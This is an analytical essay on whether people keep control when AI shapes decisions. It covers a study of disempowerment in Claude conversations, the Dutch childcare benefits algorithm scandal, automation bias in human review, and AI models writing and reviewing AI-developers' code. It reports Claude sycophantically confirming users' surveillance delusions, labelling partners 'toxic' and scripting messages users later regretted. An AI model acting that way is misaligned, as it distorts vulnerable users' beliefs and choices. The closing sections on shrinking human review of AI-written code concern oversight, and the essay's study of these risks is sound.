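The simplest case for the five questions is one person asking a chatbot what to do. The chatbot cannot end her relationship or stop her medication. It has an effect only if she acts on what it writes, so this is influence through people on the smallest scale. A loss of control seems unlikely here, since she can close the window whenever she likes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for one in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the paper's four authors were then working for Anthropic.

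### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. "Situationally" means within her circumstances, so a prisoner can be more empowered in this sense than a millionaire.

In the study's example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. A chatbot might lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might not mislead her about the facts but press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above wildlife, though she actually values wildlife more. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and let the chatbot write her public comment, which then fails to express her position.

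These three failures match parts of control as Chin and colleagues describe it. False beliefs impair sensing, borrowed value judgements impair goal-setting, and actions that don't fit her values are a failure of intervention. The definition also covers someone who comes to want whatever the machine was going to deliver, because a change of values counts as a loss of control if the new values are not authentically hers. But "authentic" is hard to apply. A neighbour might change her mind by describing what unemployment has done to his family, and she might be right to change it. A chatbot could do the same, and a transcript would not show whether it had distorted her values or improved her thinking.

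The definition does not count deference alone as disempowerment. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let others decide. A man who lets a chatbot plan his meals for a month is not disempowered if he likes the food and the plan suits what he cares about. Someone who argues with the chatbot at every turn can still be disempowered if he comes away believing something false. Sharma and colleagues also do not count the loss of a skill by itself. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, but they have satellite navigation and are no worse at seeing the world accurately or acting on their values.

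### How Claude graded its own conversations

A transcript rarely shows what the user valued before the conversation or did after it. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. They say a visit to the doctor has this potential too, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her illness. Whether the visit harms her depends on how the doctor uses that position.

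The researchers drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical requests, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the *reality distortion*, *value judgement distortion* and *action distortion* in each as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from these ratings and from machine-written summaries of similar conversations rather than the transcripts.

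Reality distortion ranges from mild, such as failing to correct a mistaken statistic, to severe, such as confirming a delusion about a government plot. Action distortion is mild when a user asks "should I send this now?" and severe when a user hands over decisions in many areas of life. Only matters that involve values count, so a student who has Claude write a science paper and submits it as his own is graded "none", but doing the same with an ethics paper is graded "mild".

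To check the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations for the three kinds of distortion and for four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as attachment to the chatbot. Opus 4.5 matched 74 per cent of these 350 labels exactly and came within one grade of 96 per cent. Coming within one grade is easy on a four-grade scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would do so for every label except "severe". In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus graded moderate or severe for at least one of the three distortions.

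Grading errors are a bigger problem for rare events. Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076 per cent of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations. If it wrongly gave that grade to one in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140, nearly half, would be mistakes. Fifty test conversations are far too few to rule out such an error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise, and the rates are probably best taken as rough orders of magnitude.

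### How often, and about what

Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its own summary of the research.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the most common kind at the mild and moderate grades and the least common at the severe grade. Many people ask a chatbot what to say to someone, but very few let one run their lives.

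Sharma and colleagues found that the rate of disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (Anthropic's chart shows closer to 9.5 per cent), compared with roughly 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all use.

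Reality distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing with users' claims, and much less often from Claude inventing facts. Users said they were under surveillance or had a divine mission, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In the value judgement cases, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users accepted its judgement. In the action cases, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions about how many hours to wait before sending them.

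Users nearly always asked for this, and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude complied. The word "ceding" is only partly accurate, because severely vulnerable users are not choosing very freely and because Anthropic trained Claude. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and potential for disempowerment was more common where users were more vulnerable.

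Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076 per cent, about 76,000 would carry severe potential for reality distortion. They consider 100 million conservative, because ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users. The estimate depends on other chatbots behaving like Claude and attracting similar users. It also counts conversations rather than people, so someone who believes he is being followed may well be counted several times a day.

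### Approval and the trend over time

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe potential had higher approval than average. Approval was below average where users seemed to have acted on a judgement or script from Claude. This is partly a result of the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average.

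Developers often use people's preferences to train their systems, which could teach a chatbot to give disempowering replies. To test this, the researchers used a preference model, which is trained to predict which of several replies people would prefer. They ran it on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

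One example from this test shows how small the difference between a disempowering reply and an alternative can be. At one in the afternoon, a user who has not eaten and has a report due at five asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies recommend eating and then going back to the report. The reply classed as disempowering states this as an instruction, while the other adds that the user knows best. The preference model favours the instruction, as many sensible people would.

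Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rate also rose within riskier topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. As models improve, fewer people may also complain about simple failures, which would make other conversations a larger share of the rated sample. Sharma and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and the trend is only weak evidence that chatbots distort people's judgement more than they used to.

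### What people do after the conversation

Some users came back within the same conversation and described what they had done. Opus found signs that people had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the sample, equal to about a tenth of the conversations graded moderate or severe for reality distortion. It found signs of actions that didn't fit the users' values in 0.018 per cent, or about 2 per cent of those graded moderate or severe for action distortion. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard the figures as a lower bound because most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot. This is plausible, but they had only a handful of real examples to check this part of the classifier against.

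Following people up gives better evidence of what they do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,302 people, run for the UK AI Security Institute. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal issue reported following the advice, as did 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems.

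However, 59.5 per cent of the control group also reported following the chatbot's advice, after a chat about hobbies. Some of them may have done so, since a chatbot can suggest a new knitting pattern, but people seem to say yes to this question rather easily. The researchers did not observe whether people acted on the advice. Following advice is also not the same as being disempowered. The researchers judged only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and kept those from reaching anybody. Most people given advice said they followed it, but they ended up no better off in well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

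Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. People do not always do this. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, reports that when Landes and colleagues varied the quality of the reasons AI systems gave for moral advice, people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. So people can still tell good reasons from bad ones, at least when an experimenter makes the difference large enough.

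### Compared with whom?

People took bad advice from friends, priests and newspaper astrologers long before chatbots existed. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group, so their rates cannot show whether Claude distorts people's judgement more than a friend or relative does. In *When AI Gives Advice*, from 2025, experts compared chatbot advice with the most popular answers on the discussion site Reddit and ranked the chatbots higher on effectiveness and warmth. Someone who switches from Reddit to a chatbot may therefore be getting better advice.

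The main evidence on the other side is a comparison by Cheng and colleagues, which *Tailored to you* also describes, in which several chatbots gave more sycophantic advice than a crowd of people did. A friend may know the partner the user is complaining about and may get bored or annoyed when the complaint is repeated, whereas a chatbot has only the user's account and keeps responding however often it is repeated. These differences probably matter most in the long conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found false beliefs growing more elaborate.

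The sample also covers only one company's consumer product, Claude, whose users do a lot of programming. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could easily have much higher rates, and one with a blunter manner could have lower ones. The prompts are public, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on Anthropic's data.

### Working without the chatbot

Experiments can measure how people manage on their own after using AI, which conversations alone cannot show. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 12 fraction problems. Some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 per cent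 and skipped 11 per cent.

The comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI help could pass that test by copying. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, used a pretest taken without AI help instead. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71 per cent against 77), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Again, in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the AI's help did worse than those who had never had it.

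How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, too short for anyone to forget how to do fractions. The people working alone also got practice that the others missed, so part of the gap comes from skill they gained rather than skill the others lost. The experiments are decent evidence that copying answers displaces practice and may make people quicker to give up, but they provide no evidence about the effects of copying answers for years.

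### Who can still stop?

For most users, the answers to the five questions are reassuring. Users set their own goals, except in the fairly rare conversations where they ask the chatbot what they should value. They can read everything it writes, but they can't tell whether it would have agreed as warmly with the opposite view. They can ignore a bad suggestion, but they can't unsend a message they sent on its advice, and it may permanently damage a relationship. Most people could manage without a chatbot, as they did a few years ago. About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence, with users asking questions such as whether to shower or eat first.

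A user who wants to stop talking to the chatbot can easily do so. But only she can close the window, and she has to make that decision with the same judgement that the chatbot may have affected. She keeps nominal control throughout, but her control is effective only if she would notice a reason to stop. Where Sharma and colleagues found people acting on false beliefs, most expressed continued belief rather than regret. By then, some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators.

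## Decisions signed by officials: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents cannot ignore a tax office that uses software to choose whom to investigate, so they have to rely on officials to catch the software's mistakes. Governments often present this arrangement, in which software recommends and a person decides, as a safeguard. It failed in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, when the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Officials signed the decisions, which gave them nominal control, but they had much less effective control over what happened to the families.

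### How the model scored an application

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. According to *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's study of the software used in the affair, the share ranges from a third for high-income families to 96 per cent for low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, so even honest families sometimes have to pay money back.

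Paying first and checking later also makes fraud easier. One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, describes the case in its July 2020 investigation report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The benefits office had focused more on fraud since 2011, partly because politicians wanted it to, and the Bulgarian case increased that focus.

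In 2013 the tax authority began to use a *risk-classification model*, a self-learning algorithm that could adjust itself as it processed more examples, without a programmer writing each change. Its developers built it by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. The model used several dozen risk factors. An application received one or more points for each factor whose criteria it met, depending on the factor's weight, and the total was its risk score. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official.

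One factor was the number of children, and another was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister, records his explanation that the office had included citizenship because of what it had found in earlier checks. That is a weak justification unless those checks were representative. If officials had checked foreigners more closely, they would have found more mistakes by foreigners even if foreigners made no more than anyone else.

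The minister also said that the model was meant to predict errors in applications. It could not distinguish fraud from mistakes in filling in a form, and the official had to make that distinction.

### From a flag to a demand for repayment

The official who received a high-scoring application was not told why it scored high. He could read the file, but he could not tell whether the model had selected it because of the number of children, the applicant's citizenship or something else. The family's payments stopped as soon as the application was selected, so the software's output took effect before anybody had judged the case.

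The official then asked the parents for more evidence and could label them as fraudsters for any error, however small. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid and cancel all future benefits because of a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the family's own contribution.

Suppose a low-income couple has childcare costs of €12,500 in a year. The state pays 96 per cent, or €12,000, and the couple owes the remaining €500 but pays only €400. If the benefit were 96 per cent of the €12,400 that the childcare centre received, the couple would be entitled to €11,904 and would have to return €96. Under this all-or-nothing reading of the law, they would have to return the full €12,000, which is 125 times as much. A rich family with the same costs and the same €100 shortfall would have to return about €4,160,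 because the state would have paid it less.

A further rule made things worse for this couple. If the tax authority had labelled parents as fraudsters and they had received more than €10,000 a year, or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, it also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against them without checking whether this was true. This second label barred them from repaying in instalments, so they owed the whole sum at once. The tax authority used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. This step involved no machine learning, but the rule left officials no more room for judgement than an algorithm would have.

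Officials also had a financial reason not to look for innocent explanations. The tax authority had to seize enough money from the people it accused to show that its new fraud detection methods paid for themselves.

### Why objecting did not help

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, which made the accusation hard to rebut. The courts offered little protection either. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading, so a parent who convinced a judge that she had made a small, honest mistake could still have to repay everything.

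In 2016 and 2017 four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 that the treatment of 232 families had been disproportionately harsh. The people with legal and political responsibility still took years to acknowledge how large the problem was.

The data protection authority had trouble establishing the facts. When it asked in 2017 whether the tax authority selected applicants by nationality, the tax authority replied in writing that it did not, although citizenship was then one of the model's risk factors. The director of the benefits office withdrew the statement 21 months later, in April 2019. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that the tax authority had put his investigators on the wrong track several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit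 Persoonsgegevens*. The regulator's control over the benefits office was mediated by the office's own reporting. For a time the regulator could see only what the office chose to report, and that reporting had failed.

### The findings, the resignation and the compensation

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully in three ways, two of them discriminatory. In November 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The dates of the unlawful uses come from its decision, and the uses may have lasted longer.

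| Unlawful use of nationality | Period | Discriminatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationality | January 2016 to June 2020 | No such finding |
| Using citizenship as a factor in the risk model | March 2016 to October 2018 | Yes |
| Using nationality to investigate organised fraud | January 2016 to February 2019 | Yes |

The minister had accepted these findings in September 2020. But a year later the government argued, in reply to Amnesty International, that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. This is a poor argument, because a model that adds points for not being Dutch scores people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike.

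Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in July 2020. Its report that December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, led the entire cabinet to resign in January 2021. By then some of the families had lost their homes or their jobs, and some couples had divorced under the strain.

The exact number of victims is unknown. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each, the minimum the government had promised to everyone it had wrongly accused. These payments totalled at least €570 million, over 200 times the fine, but they cover only the first months of the scheme and do not indicate its final cost. Some parents faced a wait of years because the authorities cooperated badly and politicians kept changing the requirements. In October 2021 the responsible state secretary said that settling the affair could still take a very long time.

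The wider practice of data-driven fraud profiling also continued after the scandal. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### How much of the harm came from the software

The algorithm was only one cause of the affair, which ruined people's lives. Amnesty International, which has no wish to play down the algorithm's role, calls it a small but important part of the scandal. One way to judge how small is to consider what would have happened without each cause in turn.

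If the tax authority had kept the model but asked families to repay only what they had received in error, most of the ruinous debts would not have existed. The hypothetical couple would have faced a stopped payment, some unpleasant letters and a bill for €96. Investigating people because of their nationality would still have been unjust, and families without savings could still have suffered badly when payments stopped.

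Without the model, officials enforcing the same harsh rules would have had to choose cases in some other way. When they chose cases themselves, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led them to investigate all 6,047 applicants who had it. Some officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

Figures published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, allow a rough comparison between the risk model and CAF, a special anti-fraud team run by people. In 2014, the odds of selection for people of foreign descent were 8.39 times the odds for everyone else under the model and 16.10 times under CAF. If each had selected one in 100 other applicants, the model would have selected about 8 in 100 people of foreign descent and CAF about 14 in 100. CAF's selections were more lopsided, but it was looking for organised fraud, so it and the model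 were choosing cases for different purposes.

The ratio for the model dates from two years before March 2016, the earliest point at which the regulator established that the model used citizenship. The model may have used citizenship before then, but "foreign descent" also covers many Dutch citizens, to whom that factor did not apply. Other factors that are more common among people of foreign descent therefore probably contributed to the ratio, and deleting the citizenship question would not have made the selection even-handed.

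This evidence isn't enough to calculate what percentage of the harm the software caused. That would require knowing how many victims came to officials' attention through the model, through CAF or in some other way, and what would have happened to each of them otherwise. The software seems to have had a substantial effect on who suffered and probably some effect on how many, since it let the office pick suspects from over half a million households. It had little effect on how much each victim suffered. Legislators, officials and judges determined that, and they could have done so without the software.

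### Whether reviewers catch a system's mistakes

A better-informed official might have stopped some of these cases. Long before current AI systems existed, researchers began studying how often people in that position correct a system's errors. They use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise less. It produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it.

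Skitka and colleagues demonstrated both in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had only the instruments, which were always right. Others also had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and was usually but not always right. Participants with the aid were worse at noticing events it had missed, and sometimes followed its advice even when it conflicted with the instruments.

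Field evidence from some settings is consistent with this. Fussey and Murray observed London police trials of live facial recognition, in which officers decided whether to act on each match. Officers judged 26 of the 42 matches credible, but only eight were verifiably correct. Their review had some value, since they rejected 16 matches, but most of the people they stopped had been misidentified.

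Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews this literature and finds that people sometimes defer to algorithms too much and sometimes override them too readily. In several parts of the United States, judges have plenty of discretion over pretrial release, and it makes their decisions worse. They often reject a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and they tend to treat Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score.

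In the experiments Green cites, explaining an algorithm's output often made people trust it more, even when it was wrong. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Telling Dutch officials the reasons for each score might not have improved their judgement of individual files, but it would have shown hundreds of civil servants every day that applicants were getting points for being foreign, and one of them might have objected.

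The best counter-example comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied decisions made while a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could also draw on what the caller had told them and the family's records.

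### The argument that a required check makes things worse

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made *solely* by machine, which an agency can avoid by having an official sign. Others require that officials keep their discretion, or that oversight be "meaningful", a word none of the policies defines. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, so the requirement does harm by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe to use and by shifting the blame for its errors from the leaders who bought it to the junior official who signed.

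His example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin judgment. The state's supreme court knew of concerns about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but it let judges consult the tool in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green persuasively objects that a score can improve sentences only if it sometimes changes them, so there is no reason to have one that may only confirm what the judge would have done anyway.

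He makes a similar point about overrides. An algorithm that needs frequent correction should be improved or withdrawn, and an instruction to correct it often is not a substitute for either. (How often reviewers actually override a system is also poor evidence of how well they do it.)

The reply is that Green's evidence counts against badly designed review more than against review in general. The hotline staff in Allegheny did catch errors, and unlike the London officers, they had a good deal of independent information about each case. Reviewers also need time and the power to reject the algorithm's output and have that decision stand. Learning later whether they were right probably helps too, but officials who process benefit claims rarely do. Green could accept most of this, since he does not want to abolish human review. He wants agencies to produce evidence that a particular form of it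 works *before* they adopt an algorithm, and to obtain public approval on that basis. The disagreement is mainly about how often an agency could pass such a test.

The Dutch tax authority would almost certainly have failed it, since it gave its reviewers no reasons for the scores. But the public approval Green calls for might not have protected the families. The authority introduced the model in 2013, when politicians were demanding toughness on benefit fraud, and a vote then could easily have approved it.

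The affair also shows that a reviewer can be right about a case and still do great harm. When an official confirmed the model's suspicion that a signature was missing, it often was missing, and the rule still led to a demand for €12,000. Better review of the algorithm would not have helped that family.

### The Chinese ship

A human check reportedly stopped a dangerous mistake in the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the most detailed retelling, Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst with US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about information on the ship's manifest. The chatbot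 combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report, which circulated within the military looking like any other.

Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and called off the operation.

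This account rests on four unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii responded to CNN's request for comment. Many other outlets carried the story, but they relied on CNN, so they don't independently confirm it. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The outline is plausible, but the details could well change.

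If the account is accurate, only the last check caught the error. The analyst missed it first, and the commanders initially believed the report. Defense One (2026) had warned of this danger in intelligence work in March, citing the research on cognitive surrender. An error also tends to gain credibility as it is passed along, because each reader assumes that the previous one checked it.

The last check probably worked because the decision was so big. Boarding a Chinese ship could have started a war, so senior people had a strong reason to look again, and they had the authority to stop. They could also trace the claim to its source. A Dutch official handling one of thousands of files had neither the same reason to look again nor the means to do so, and if he was wrong, the family suffered for it.

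One success is also weak evidence of how often such checks succeed. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the military had no common standard for catching them. If nobody catches such an error, it may remain in the files as intelligence.

### Who was in control of the benefits?

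In the Dutch case, politicians wanted less fraud, and the tax authority turned that into a target for how much money to recover. The model had no part in setting either goal, and the government could have changed them in any year.

Seeing what the system did was much harder. Officials saw a ranking without reasons, parents received a demand without an explanation, and the regulator received a false answer. But somebody inside the tax authority knew that the model used citizenship.

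The tax authority could also stop the system at any time. It removed the citizenship factor in October 2018 without any obstruction from the software. Ministers, parliament and the courts could have intervened much earlier. The families, who had no such power, lost control of their finances to the state, which kept control of the software throughout.

The state can return money with compensation on top, though slowly. It cannot give back the years, and no payment restores a marriage.

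The tax authority could have managed without the model fairly easily. The Netherlands had paid childcare benefits for eight years before the model was introduced. Officials could have checked a random sample of applications instead, which would also have let them test whether the model was any better than chance at finding mistakes.

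## AI systems that help build AI systems

The Dutch tax authority delegated one task to its model, choosing which applications officials should check. AI developers have delegated far more, and much faster. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code until February 2025, and more than 80 per cent fifteen months later. The people delegating this work know as much about the technology as anyone, so their experience is a fair test of whether expertise is enough to keep control. Their work also matters more than most programming because it produces the next AI system. Anthropic and OpenAI both discuss a possible end point, *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, but neither claims to have reached it.

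### What the companies count

The 80 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It is the share of lines added to the company's production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a spokesperson's estimate of 70 to 90 per cent. The June figure falls within that range, so the two don't show whether the share rose in between.

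The share of lines written by AI also doesn't show who made the decisions. An engineer may specify everything that matters about 200 lines of code, or ask for "something that fixes this" and leave almost every decision to the AI, but the lines count as written by AI either way. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

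In September Anthropic published an index that comes closer to measuring delegation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

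"Leads" therefore describes work under human supervision, but the index doesn't measure how good that supervision is. At AL4, the supervisor could be reading every line or only skimming a summary. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other work records, so Claude was in effect grading its own contribution. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is probably too large to be entirely grading error, but the exact figure deserves little weight until outsiders have checked it.

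On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it now has an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much human help it may have. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

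By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was also running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. An agent that spends all night on a dead end raises the figure as much as one that spends all night solving the problem.

Both companies report that people still choose the direction of research. OpenAI points out that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence, because a decision as important as abandoning a project can take one sentence, while programming a project takes thousands of lines. Anthropic tested the models' judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next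 step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of April 2026 won 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. But Anthropic had picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other cases, where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The models seem to be useful for a second opinion but still a poor substitute for a good researcher's judgement.

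All these figures are self-reported, and it isn't obvious which way that biases them, since a company may want both to impress investors with its progress and to reassure the public that people are in charge. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. Staff surveys don't provide that evidence. The median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that AI let them produce about four times as much, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

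### When there is more code than reviewers can read

People supervise code mostly by reviewing it. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it before it is merged. AI has made writing the change much quicker, but a person still has to understand it, and that may take longer if nobody on the team wrote it.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the result, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

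The reviewers' workload grew first. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer then roughly doubled the number they approved without comment, while still commenting on about three a month. The company also expanded its AI review bots' coverage from about 19 to about 84 per cent of pull requests, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

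These percentages understate the change because the total was growing too. Applying them to the growth in volume gives rough numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that no human reviewed had grown ninefold. People were also commenting on more changes than before, which a manager could truthfully present as more oversight.

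Any harm is hard to find. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss hidden defects and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. A company would also be slow to notice these problems once fewer people were reading its code.

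Reviewers do not seem to have let AI-written code through more easily than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as the rest, and they received about 9 per cent more comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those from people. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Both results could be true if a few contentious changes receive most of the comments.

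He and colleagues studied one company, which doesn't build frontier AI models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did, but the gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Developers classed as "fleet operators" had the lowest review rate, at below 30 per cent, or around 40 per cent in repositories that were active throughout. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agentic coding tools came into use, so old habits explain part of this. Companies may also treat their public code more or less carefully than the private code that trains their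 best models.

The evidence about that private code comes mainly from Anthropic's own account, which describes human review as a new bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic tested this retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so this is an improvement, though the review would still have missed the rest. The test also used older code, more of which was written by people. When Claude both writes and reviews code, it may overlook the same mistakes twice.

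### The pauses of 2026

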